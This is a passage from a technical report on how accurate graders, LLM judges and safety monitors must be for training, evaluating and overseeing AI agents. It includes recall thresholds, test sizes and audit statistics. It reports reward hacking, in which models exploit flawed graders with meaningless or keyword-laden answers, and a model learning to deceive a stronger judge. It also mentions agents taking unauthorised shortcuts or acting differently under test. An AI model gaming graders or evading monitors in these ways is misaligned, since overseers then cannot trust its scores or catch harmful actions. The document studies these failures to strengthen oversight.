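| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

All three are good enough to train with under the theory's condition. But during training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%.

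### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

Researchers studied this kind of failure before verifiable rewards became common. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described *overoptimisation* of reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an answer is. As a model trains against such a network, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls. Verifiable rewards seemed to avoid the problem, and some researchers called exact matching against an answer key unhackable.

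Later experiments found the same divergence with checkable rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which even the rewards from a fixed program for checking logic puzzles kept rising while true performance stalled from about step 250. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one mistook more failing results for passing ones.

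Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effects of different grader errors by using arithmetic problems and deliberately flawed graders. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in one format also mostly caused a delay, because the model stopped using that format. Systematic false acceptances were much worse. When the grader accepted every answer that was numerically close, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and the model stopped improving because nearly every answer earned the same reward.

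The worst results came from a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model's accuracy was 85.6% after training with a clean grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution and still solve the problem correctly. With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result.

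The theory's condition shows why these flaws differ from random noise. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of the untrained model's wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.85. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of acceptance, and the model gains nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another. But suppose the accepted wrong answers all contain a certain phrase, and the grader accepts any answer that contains it. A wrong answer with the phrase is then always accepted, while a correct answer without it is accepted only 90% of the time. As the model puts the phrase in more of its wrong answers, the false-acceptance rate rises towards 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.1.

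A 20% error tolerance found by flipping rewards doesn't carry over to a real grader that is wrong 20% of the time. In the flipping experiments, the error rate stays at 20% whatever the model does. A real grader's error rate is an average over the answers the model happened to write when someone measured it, so it can change as the model's answers change.

### Which flaws will the model find?

A flaw can affect training only if the model produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two frequencies to get a flaw's *exposure*, the number of rewards it is likely to earn per training step. If 1.25% of a model's answers consist of a lone opening bracket, the grader accepts 60% of these, and each step uses 256 answers, the exposure is

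$$256 \times 0.0125 \times 0.6 = 1.92$$

Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with seven different judges. In most runs, they first taught the model to produce 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer at different rates. The model came to exploit at least one of these kinds in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The model did not come to exploit any kind with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps.

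More accurate judges weren't necessarily harder to exploit. A judge with a measured accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one with an accuracy of 0.933 was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. A meaningless answer has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only accepted answer in a group of eight, but about 0.5 when it is one of six accepted answers. Because the model rarely writes correct answers to hard problems, it can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader even if the grader accepts correct answers more often than meaningless ones.

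These experiments made exploitation easier than normal. Without the preparation, only 19 of 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 flaws, and the three unprepared runs showed no exploitation. Gupta and Joshi also describe a set of incomplete unit tests that inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on other problems. The tests' false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares degraded graders with an exact one throughout training. In that comparison, errors that preserved the ranking of answers did no harm, even when a language model was the judge, but graders that accepted too much lowered the true reward.

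*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of such results. The first is that training is robust to false acceptances, and any exploitation was already present in the starting model. The second is that training amplifies the exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' results partly support both, since a flaw had to be present at the start but then spread during training.

### Writing the requirement

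The theory gives a first limit. If a team can afford 25% more training than a perfect grader would need, $J$ has to be at least about 0.8. That allows 20 percentage points of error in total, and the team should give most of them to false rejections, which the model can't turn into rewards for wrong answers. A complete requirement might read:

> The grader must accept at most 5% of wrong answers and reject at most 15% of correct ones, measured on the current model's answers to its training problems. It must meet both limits overall and on the hard problems alone. Before training, no known type of wrong answer may have an exposure above one reward per step. Every ten steps, a trusted check not used in the reward examines a random sample of accepted answers. Training stops if the share of wrong answers in the sample rises twice in a row, or if the grader's average reward rises while the score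 from the trusted check falls.

The limit of one reward per step is about half the level at which exploitation began in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. It comes from one small model and short runs, so a team should treat it as a starting point. In some runs, the model first exploited one flaw and later switched to another because the judge accepted it more often, even though the second flaw had earned less than 1.5 rewards per step at the start. The exposure calculation therefore can't replace the checks during training.

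Suppose the fleet's operator trains its agents with a grader that accepts every finished task, including those in which the agent took an unauthorised shortcut. If agents take such shortcuts in 1 in 10,000 tasks and each training step includes 256 graded tasks, the grader rewards a shortcut about once every 39 steps. On a hard type of task where agents take shortcuts 1% of the time, it rewards 2.6 shortcuts per step, and the operator shouldn't start training. If training raised the share of harmful tasks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the monitor stayed the same, the fleet would have 50 incidents a year instead of five.

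The trusted check must run often because exploitation can spread within a few dozen steps. It must also be hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also deceived the stronger judge meant to measure true quality. Where possible, the check should use different evidence, such as running the code or having people read the answers.

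If the check finds an exploited flaw, the team can repair the grader and start again from an earlier version of the model. Sometimes the repair is simple: *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent learned to exploit the benchmark's grader during training and that one additional check stopped it. But Lyu and colleagues also ran four experiments in which a rule blocked one known flaw from the start, and in all four the model exploited another flaw. The team therefore has to measure the error rates and exposures again after a repair.

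## How accurate must an evaluator be when it measures or chooses?

Developers also use evaluators to compare models and to pick one answer out of several. The accuracy they need depends on the size of the gap between the models, or on the gain the team wants from picking an answer.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

If a model answers a share $x$ of test questions correctly, an imperfect judge passes a share $y = \delta_a + Jx$, where $\delta_a$ and $\delta_r$ are again the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates and $J = 1-\delta_a-\delta_r$. Solving for $x$ gives the true pass rate:

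$$x = \frac{y-\delta_a}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Without the correction, the measured rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates the pass rate of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for any model that is right more often. A model that is right half the time appears to score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to score 87%.

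If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $J$. At a $J$ of 0.8, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4. The number of cases needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the team needs roughly $1/0.8^2$, or 1.56, times as many cases as it would with a perfect judge.

For example, suppose two models have true pass rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, and each is tested on its own random sample of questions. With a perfect judge, a team needs about 1,570 answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a judge that is wrong on 10% of both correct and incorrect answers, it needs about 2,450. The increase is proportionally larger when most answers are wrong, because false acceptances add random variation. For true pass rates of 15% and 20%, the same judge error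 rate roughly doubles the number of answers needed per model, from about 900 to 1,790.

That is often affordable, since automatic verdicts cost little. But when both models answer the same questions, a judge's overall $J$ may understate the shrinkage. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the shrinkage then depends on the judge's $J$ on the questions that only one model gets right, which may be harder to judge than the rest.

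### When does a judge beat human labels alone?

To use the correction, a team needs to know $\delta_a$ and $\delta_r$. It can estimate them by having people label some of the answers that the judge has graded, but this adds uncertainty. With $n$ judged answers, $m_0$ labelled incorrect answers and $m_1$ labelled correct ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + \frac{(1-x)^2\,\delta_a(1-\delta_a)}{m_0} + \frac{x^2\,\delta_r(1-\delta_r)}{m_1}\right]$$

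Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with small adjustments. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the bias was small.

The formula also shows when the judge isn't worth using. Suppose the true pass rate is 50% and people have labelled 200 answers, half of them correct. With the judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 8.9 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. If the team ignored the judge and used only the 200 labels, the margin would be 6.9 points.

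With many labels and unlimited judged answers, the judge gives the more precise estimate when

$$x(1-x) \ge \frac{(1-x)\,\delta_a(1-\delta_a) + x\,\delta_r(1-\delta_r)}{J^2}$$

If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, this holds when the true pass rate is within $\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(4J^2)}$ of one half. This requires a $J$ of at least 0.71, whatever the pass rate.

| Accuracy on both correct and incorrect answers | $J$ | True pass rates at which the judge beats labels alone |
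|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | None |
| 85.4% | 0.71 | 50% only |
| 90% | 0.80 | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1% to 99% |

Many current judges fall short of this. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough at any pass rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The Chatbot Arena result may partly reflect differences in taste, since the test counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the user's vote.

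The table applies only to the Rogan–Gladen correction. Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce random variation. According to Li, the version with the best weighting makes each label worth $1/(1-c^2)$ labels, where $c$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. That factor is never below 1. For the judge in the example above, $c^2$ is 0.375, so the 200 labels would be worth 320.

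Despite this advantage, prediction-powered inference isn't always the better choice. Lee and colleagues show that its standard form gives biased results if the share of correct answers in the labelled set differs from the share in the test set, which can easily happen when a team reuses old labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

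A judge must be much more accurate to measure rare events. Suppose the fleet's operator uses a judge with a recall of 0.947 to estimate how common harmful tasks are. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, the judge improves on human labels through this correction only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.0085%. That limit is 85 times stricter than the ceiling set by the reviewers' workload. Having people check every flagged task and count only the confirmed cases would be more practical.

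### Can a judge put two models in the wrong order?

A judge whose error rates differ between two models can rank the worse one higher, and a larger sample will only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Suppose an old version of a model answers 50% of questions correctly and a new version 55%. The judge wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers from both. It rejects 10% of the old version's correct answers but 20% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style. The old version then scores 50% and the new one 48.5%.

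Li splits the judged gap into two parts:

$$\text{judged gap} = J_{\text{old}}\,\Delta x + B$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the true gap and $B$ is the effect of the change in the judge's errors. $B$ equals the change in the share of correct answers the judge accepts times the new version's true pass rate, plus the change in the share of incorrect answers the judge accepts times the new version's true failure rate. In the example, $B$ is $-0.10 \times 0.55$, or −5.5 points, which outweighs the 4 points left from the true gap.

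The judge ranks the two versions correctly if $|B|$ is smaller than $J_{\text{old}}\Delta x$. A judge with a $J$ of 0.8 will therefore detect a 5-point improvement if the change in its errors shifts the result by less than 4 points. For a 1-point improvement, the limit is 0.8 points. This requirement is often harder to meet than the one on $J$, because developers usually compare versions that perform similarly.

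Li tested how often this matters on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations, using software tests as the reference. Three judges each judged all 20 pairs, and in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two configurations. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the software tests couldn't establish. In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. Whether that was an error depends on whether the habit matters to customers.

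A judge's errors can also depend on how capable the tested model is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones, which makes the models look more alike than they are. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and it can reject a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. For coding agents, however, Li found that judges accepted a larger share of failed repairs when the agent was more capable, which favours the stronger agent.

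An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs that checked answers to hard questions against a known solution. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but on the questions where a few designs disagreed with the rest, some models made only false acceptances and others only false rejections. If two judges were each 96.5% accurate, and one made only false acceptances while the other made only false rejections, their pass rates for the same answers would differ by 7 percentage points.

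*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar problem in comparisons between prompts. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer recorded whether the model made an unsupported claim. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. There were few cases per prompt, so that spread could be due to chance.

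The comparison itself is better evidence. On 300 matched cases, the scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims with a prompt expressing certainty than with a neutral one. When a second language model labelled the same responses, the measured difference was 2.3 points, and the true difference could have been zero. The second model's labels aren't ground truth either, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from the two results.

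### Why an old correction can make things worse

Teams can correct each version's score with the judge's measured error rates, but they often have labels only for the old version. Applying the error rates from those labels to the new version removes the shrinkage but divides $B$ by $J_{\text{old}}$, which enlarges it. In the example, the new version's corrected score is $(0.485-0.10)/0.8$, or 48.1%. The new version still looks worse than the old one, and the error in the gap grows from 6.5 points to 6.9.

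On the coding agents, Li found that reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the increase probably comes from random error in the estimated rates, which the correction also magnifies.

Measuring the error rates separately for each condition avoids this bias but requires many labels. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, Crayton's corrected difference for one pair of prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. It is usually better to have people label both versions' outputs on the same tasks and compare those labels directly. Adding the judge's verdicts to this comparison improves precision only slightly. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed Li's interval by 5%, because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves little difference for the judge to predict.

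### Scoring against a reference system

Another way to limit the effect of a judge's errors is to report each score relative to a reference system scored by the same judge. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons that does this. The benchmark tests a chatbot with prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of language models judges whether each response violates the rules. The judges' errors appeared to be the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. MLCommons had designed the group to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses.

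The benchmark divides a system's violation rate by a reference rate, which comes from the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of at most 0.5 earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute violation rate of at most 0.1%.

The ratio cancels the judge's errors completely only for a system that is exactly as safe as the reference. Suppose the judges flag 92% of violations and 2% of safe responses, and the reference truly violates the rules 1% of the time. The grades then come out like this:

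| True violation rate | True ratio | Deserved grade | Judged ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 0.69 | Good |
| 0.4% | 0.4 | Very Good | 0.81 | Good |
| 1% | 1 | Good | 1 | Good |
| 3% | 3 | Poor | 1.62 | Fair |

False alarms push every system towards "Good". A perfectly safe system could reach "Very Good" only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.9%, and "Excellent" only if it were no more than 0.1%. These error rates are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades. The ratio also doesn't correct for errors that differ between the tested system and the reference.

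### Equally accurate judges can give different answers

Judge set-ups that are about equally accurate can still label many items differently, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the choice between them is unimportant. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Across eight reasonable versions of the prompt and output format, the model's labels matched those of human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different versions.

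Some of that variation is random, since two runs of the same set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The repeat runs also came about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model could explain some of the remaining difference.

How accurate an evaluator must be depends on the size of the differences that a report relies on. The same five topics were the most common in all eight versions, so a report could safely list them, but it could not safely name the most common one because the top two swapped places in three versions.

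Dropping the disputed questions doesn't solve the problem. Doing so raised the default version's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, and it removed half of the questions about public lands. Agreement between versions didn't prove that a label was correct either. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

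### Choosing the best of several answers

An evaluator can also improve a system's output by choosing among several candidate answers. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer. As with retries in long tasks, extra attempts can't remove the errors that the checker accepts. If a model is right 30% of the time and the checker misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect answers, 79% of accepted answers are correct, however long the model keeps trying. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about using repeated attempts to match stronger models with weaker ones. On two sets of programming problems, it found that a model's false-positive rate was closely related to how often the model was right at the first attempt.

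Extra attempts can do harm. On a problem that the model can't solve, this checker would accept at least one of ten wrong answers 65% of the time. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the model should stop early, and Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

A judge can instead rank a fixed set of candidates. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures *ranking accuracy*, the probability that a judge places a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%, and the judge did worse than that on questions where the model almost never produced a correct answer.

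The pattern persisted when every set contained exactly two correct and six incorrect candidates, so a small number of correct candidates probably doesn't explain it. More likely, questions that are hard for the model also lead to wrong answers that look convincing. A judge's average ranking accuracy can therefore be misleading for hard questions, where a good choice would be most valuable.

Ji and colleagues then compared ways of choosing from sets of eight candidates:

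| Method | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Pick at random | 42.5% |
| Take the most common answer | 63.8% |
| Take the judge's top choice | 69.0% |
| Count votes, weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.8% to 71.0% |

The judge helped most when correct answers were present but outnumbered. When more than five in eight, but not all, of the model's answers to a question were correct, taking the judge's top choice was 3.2 points worse than voting. The judge's advantage over voting was 13.5 points with two candidate answers but had disappeared by 16, because voting improves as correct answers accumulate.

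### How good must the ranking be?

With two candidates, a team can work out the required ranking accuracy from the gain it wants. If both candidates are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. Let $d$ be the share of questions where exactly one is right, and $A$ the judge's ranking accuracy on those questions. Picking at random succeeds on half of them and the judge succeeds on a share $A$, so

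$$\text{gain} = d\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{gain}}{d}$$

If each of two candidates is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance $d$ that exactly one is right is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 0.48. A gain of 10 points then requires a ranking accuracy of 71%, and a gain of 20 points requires 92%. A perfect judge gains 24 points. If the candidates tend to make the same mistakes and $d$ is only 0.2, that maximum falls to 10 points. A team should measure $d$ before it pays for a better judge, since more varied candidates may improve accuracy for less money.

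A judge must be more accurate when it chooses from a larger set. To pick the one correct answer out of eight, it has to rank that answer above all seven others. If the seven comparisons were independent, the judge would need a ranking accuracy of about 98.5% to succeed 90% of the time. The required accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because an answer that clearly beats one rival is likely to beat the others too.

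The fleet's operator could have an agent draft two plans for each task and let a judge choose the safer one. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful and the two drafts go wrong independently. A judge with a ranking accuracy of 90% would then cut the harmful tasks from 100 a year to about 20. If the other safeguards and the monitor worked as well as before on those 20, the fleet would have about one incident a year, a limit that improving the monitor alone could not reach. But two drafts from the same agent will often contain the same harmful step. If half of harmful drafts shared their harmful step with the other draft, about 60 harmful tasks a year would remain, leading to three incidents.

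## How can one show that a component meets its requirement?

The fleet's monitor needs a recall of at least 0.947 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.73%. A long enough test can make it unlikely that a monitor that fails to meet these limits passes, although no finite test can prove that a monitor meets them. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means a monitor exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

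### How many test cases does it take?

If a monitor's true success rate is $s$, it gets $n$ independent cases right with probability $s^n$. For a test that allows no errors, the team sets $s$ to the required rate and makes $n$ large enough to push this probability down to $1-c$, where $c$ is the confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln s}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's recall is at least 0.947 requires testing it on 56 harmful cases and having it catch them all. For a recall of at least 0.99, it must catch all of 299 cases. Showing that its false-positive rate is at most 0.73% requires 409 harmless cases without a false alarm. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed, with no errors, is about 3 divided by the permitted error rate.

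Each error makes the test longer:

| Errors in the test | Cases to show recall of 0.947 | Cases to show recall of 0.99 | Cases to show false-positive rate of 0.73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 299 | 409 |
| 1 | 88 | 473 | 648 |
| 2 | 117 | 628 | 861 |
| 3 | 144 | 773 | 1,060 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 56 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 88, a monitor exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and does so about 7% of the time.

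A good monitor is most likely to fail the shortest test, which allows no misses. A monitor with a true recall of 0.98 has a 32% chance of catching all 56 positive cases in that test, but a 67% chance of passing a longer test that allows up to three misses in 144.

### Where do the harmful cases come from?

Harmless cases are easy to collect because the fleet completes 409 tasks in under four hours, though someone still has to confirm that they are harmless. But only about 100 harmful cases occur each year, and only 50 of those get past the other safeguards. Even if the monitor caught all 50, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that its recall is at least 0.942. Showing a recall of at least 0.99 would take six years without a miss, and the operator would have to be sure of hearing about every miss.

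The team has to show recall mostly on constructed cases, such as staged attacks or altered recordings of real tasks. The resulting confidence bound covers only cases like these. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise argue that test results for ordinary software predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of use. At the time, nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

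Anthropic's coding classifier missed real dangerous actions about three times as often as synthetic ones. If the fleet's monitor might do the same, its miss rate on constructed cases has to stay below about 1.8% instead of 5.3%, which takes 169 constructed cases without a miss. The factor of three is itself a rough guess, and testing more constructed cases won't improve it. (Agents that behave differently when they detect a test would add to the gap.)

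Constructed cases also tend to resemble each other. If a team writes ten scenarios and generates 30 variations of each, and the monitor handles all variations of a scenario alike, the team learns about as much from the 300 cases as it would from ten. Real harmful tasks are therefore worth keeping. The team can replay them against every new version of the monitor, as long as the developers haven't used them to tune it.

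### The old limit on testing

Safety engineers worked out decades ago that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

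Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a component has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of $10^9$ failure-free hours, it must already have run for $10^9$ hours without failing.

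The fleet's requirement is far from this region. Butler and Finelli also note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system with the same mission target and one input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. The fleet's monitor faces one harmful task a week, and a team can test it on hundreds in a day. But if a single miss could be catastrophic and the operator could accept a miss rate of only one in a million, the monitor would have to catch about three million realistic harmful cases without a miss. The team would have enough computing time to run that many cases, but nobody could write them all and label them reliably.

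In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their argument and note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the part of the test that decides whether each answer was right. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as a failure probability of $10^{-4}$. A team can support a claim at some level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence depend on the system and on the other evidence about it.

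### Counting evidence from before the test

A team usually knows something about a monitor before testing it, perhaps from results for an earlier version or a record of similar monitors that worked. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets the team use this evidence without overstating it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

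An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible error rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative version asks only for beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 2%". It then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. If the test produces no errors, the result is

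$$\text{confidence} = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

where $a$ is the prior confidence that the error rate is at most $t$, and $b$ is the limit that the team has to show. The worst-case prior puts every good monitor exactly at $t$ and every bad one just above $b$, where they are hardest to tell apart.

With 90% prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 2%, the fleet's team reaches 95% confidence in the 5.3% limit after 22 harmful cases without a miss. With only 50% prior confidence, it needs 86, more than the 56 that the ordinary test requires. The ordinary test's 95% limits how often a monitor that exceeds the limit would pass, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this monitor meets the limit. If $t$ equals $b$, the terms in $n$ cancel and no amount of testing raises confidence above $a$, so the prior evidence has to support a miss rate below the limit.

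The obvious weakness is $a$. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A supplier would need eight successful monitors in a row to justify a 90% chance of success for the ninth, and the ninth would have to be similar to the first eight.

### What the records have to contain

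*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to records that lack detail. "Fidelity" here means whether the records show which failures were misses and which were false alarms, not how closely test data resemble real use.

As long as there are no failures, taking the type of failure into account makes no difference. In their example, an assessor of a vehicle's safety monitor starts out 90% sure that its failure probability is below about $10^{-10}$ and wants to be 95% sure of a somewhat looser limit. After about $9\times10^{11}$ correct classifications, the monitor fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure calculates that about $10^{10}$ more correct classifications would restore the lost confidence. Taking the type into account raises this to about $10^{13}$. If the assessor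 can't rule out that a good monitor practically never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of further correct classifications would restore the confidence.

A monitor with a very low total failure rate might raise occasional false alarms but never miss anything. If the one observed failure is a miss, such a monitor can't have produced it, so on the most sceptical reading only bad monitors are left. An assessor who doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error overlooks this possibility, and the supposedly conservative answer is too optimistic.

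The fleet has separate limits for misses and false alarms, so its operator needs to record them separately. If old logs give only the total number of errors, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest.

Recording the type of error can take work, because when the monitor stops a task, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. A reviewer has to reconstruct it from the log or replay the task in a sandbox. Even if an interrupted task later succeeds, the interruption may still have been necessary.

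If the assessor has any doubt that successive cases are independent, conservative confidence first rises as failure-free cases accumulate and then falls, eventually to zero, because a very long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. The results also apply only until someone changes the software or its surroundings.

### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

Constructed cases can't show how much the monitor misses in live traffic. To estimate that, the operator can have people examine a random sample of the tasks that the monitor let through. If reviewers have confirmed $C$ harmful tasks among the flagged ones, and an audit of $k$ out of $U$ unflagged tasks finds $m$ harmful ones, the estimate is

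$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{C}{C+U\,m/k}$$

This works well enough when harm is common. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a year, and its monitor flags 15,000 of them, 9,000 correctly. An audit of 5,000 unflagged tasks finds five harmful ones, or 0.1%, which implies 985 missed tasks and a recall of 0.90. Because the audit found only five, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged tasks that are harmful is wide, from 0.03% to 0.23%. That corresponds to between 320 and 2,300 missed tasks, and a recall between 0.80 and 0.97.

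On the fleet, the same audit would probably find no harmful tasks. The monitor lets about 992,700 tasks through, and if it meets its requirement, only two or three of them are harmful. Finding no harmful tasks in a sample of 5,000 shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 600 got through. If the monitor caught 47 harmful tasks, its recall could still be as low as 0.07.

With 47 caught, three misses would bring recall down to 0.94, so the audit has to be large enough to rule out three misses. If it covers a share $f$ of the unflagged tasks, the probability that it finds none of the three is $(1-f)^3$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is 63%. The operator would then have to review 627,000 tasks a year, which would leave little reason to use a monitor.

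The operator can do better by auditing suspicious tasks more heavily. If every missed task were among the 1% of unflagged tasks with the highest suspicion scores, about 6,300 reviews would be enough. But the operator can't check that assumption without many more reviews, since a task that completely evades the monitor gets a low score. A small random sample of the remaining tasks, like OpenAI's 5% sample of unflagged traffic, can still reveal a large failure.

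### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations assume that someone knows which cases are really harmful. If some of the cases labelled harmful are in fact harmless, the monitor gets blamed for passing them. When a share $v$ of the "harmful" labels is correct, and the labelling errors are unrelated to the monitor's,

$$\text{measured recall} = v\rho + (1-v)\phi$$

where $\rho$ and $\phi$ are the true recall and false-positive rate.

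Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless tasks. The labellers wrongly mark nine (1%) of the harmless tasks as harmful and overlook five of the harmful ones. The "harmful" set then contains 95 harmful tasks and nine harmless ones, so $v$ is 0.913. A monitor with a true recall of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.7% would be good enough for the fleet, but its measured recall is 0.88. Its measured false-positive rate is 1.2%, because it correctly flags most of the five harmful tasks that the labellers overlooked. The monitor therefore appears to fail both limits. Once more than about 5% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, even a perfect monitor will usually appear to fail.

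Labelling errors are more dangerous when the monitor makes the same ones, because they hide its misses. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful tasks and the labellers overlook eight of the ten it misses, its measured recall is 90/92, or 0.98, although its true recall is 0.90. This could easily happen if a similar language model supplies the labels.

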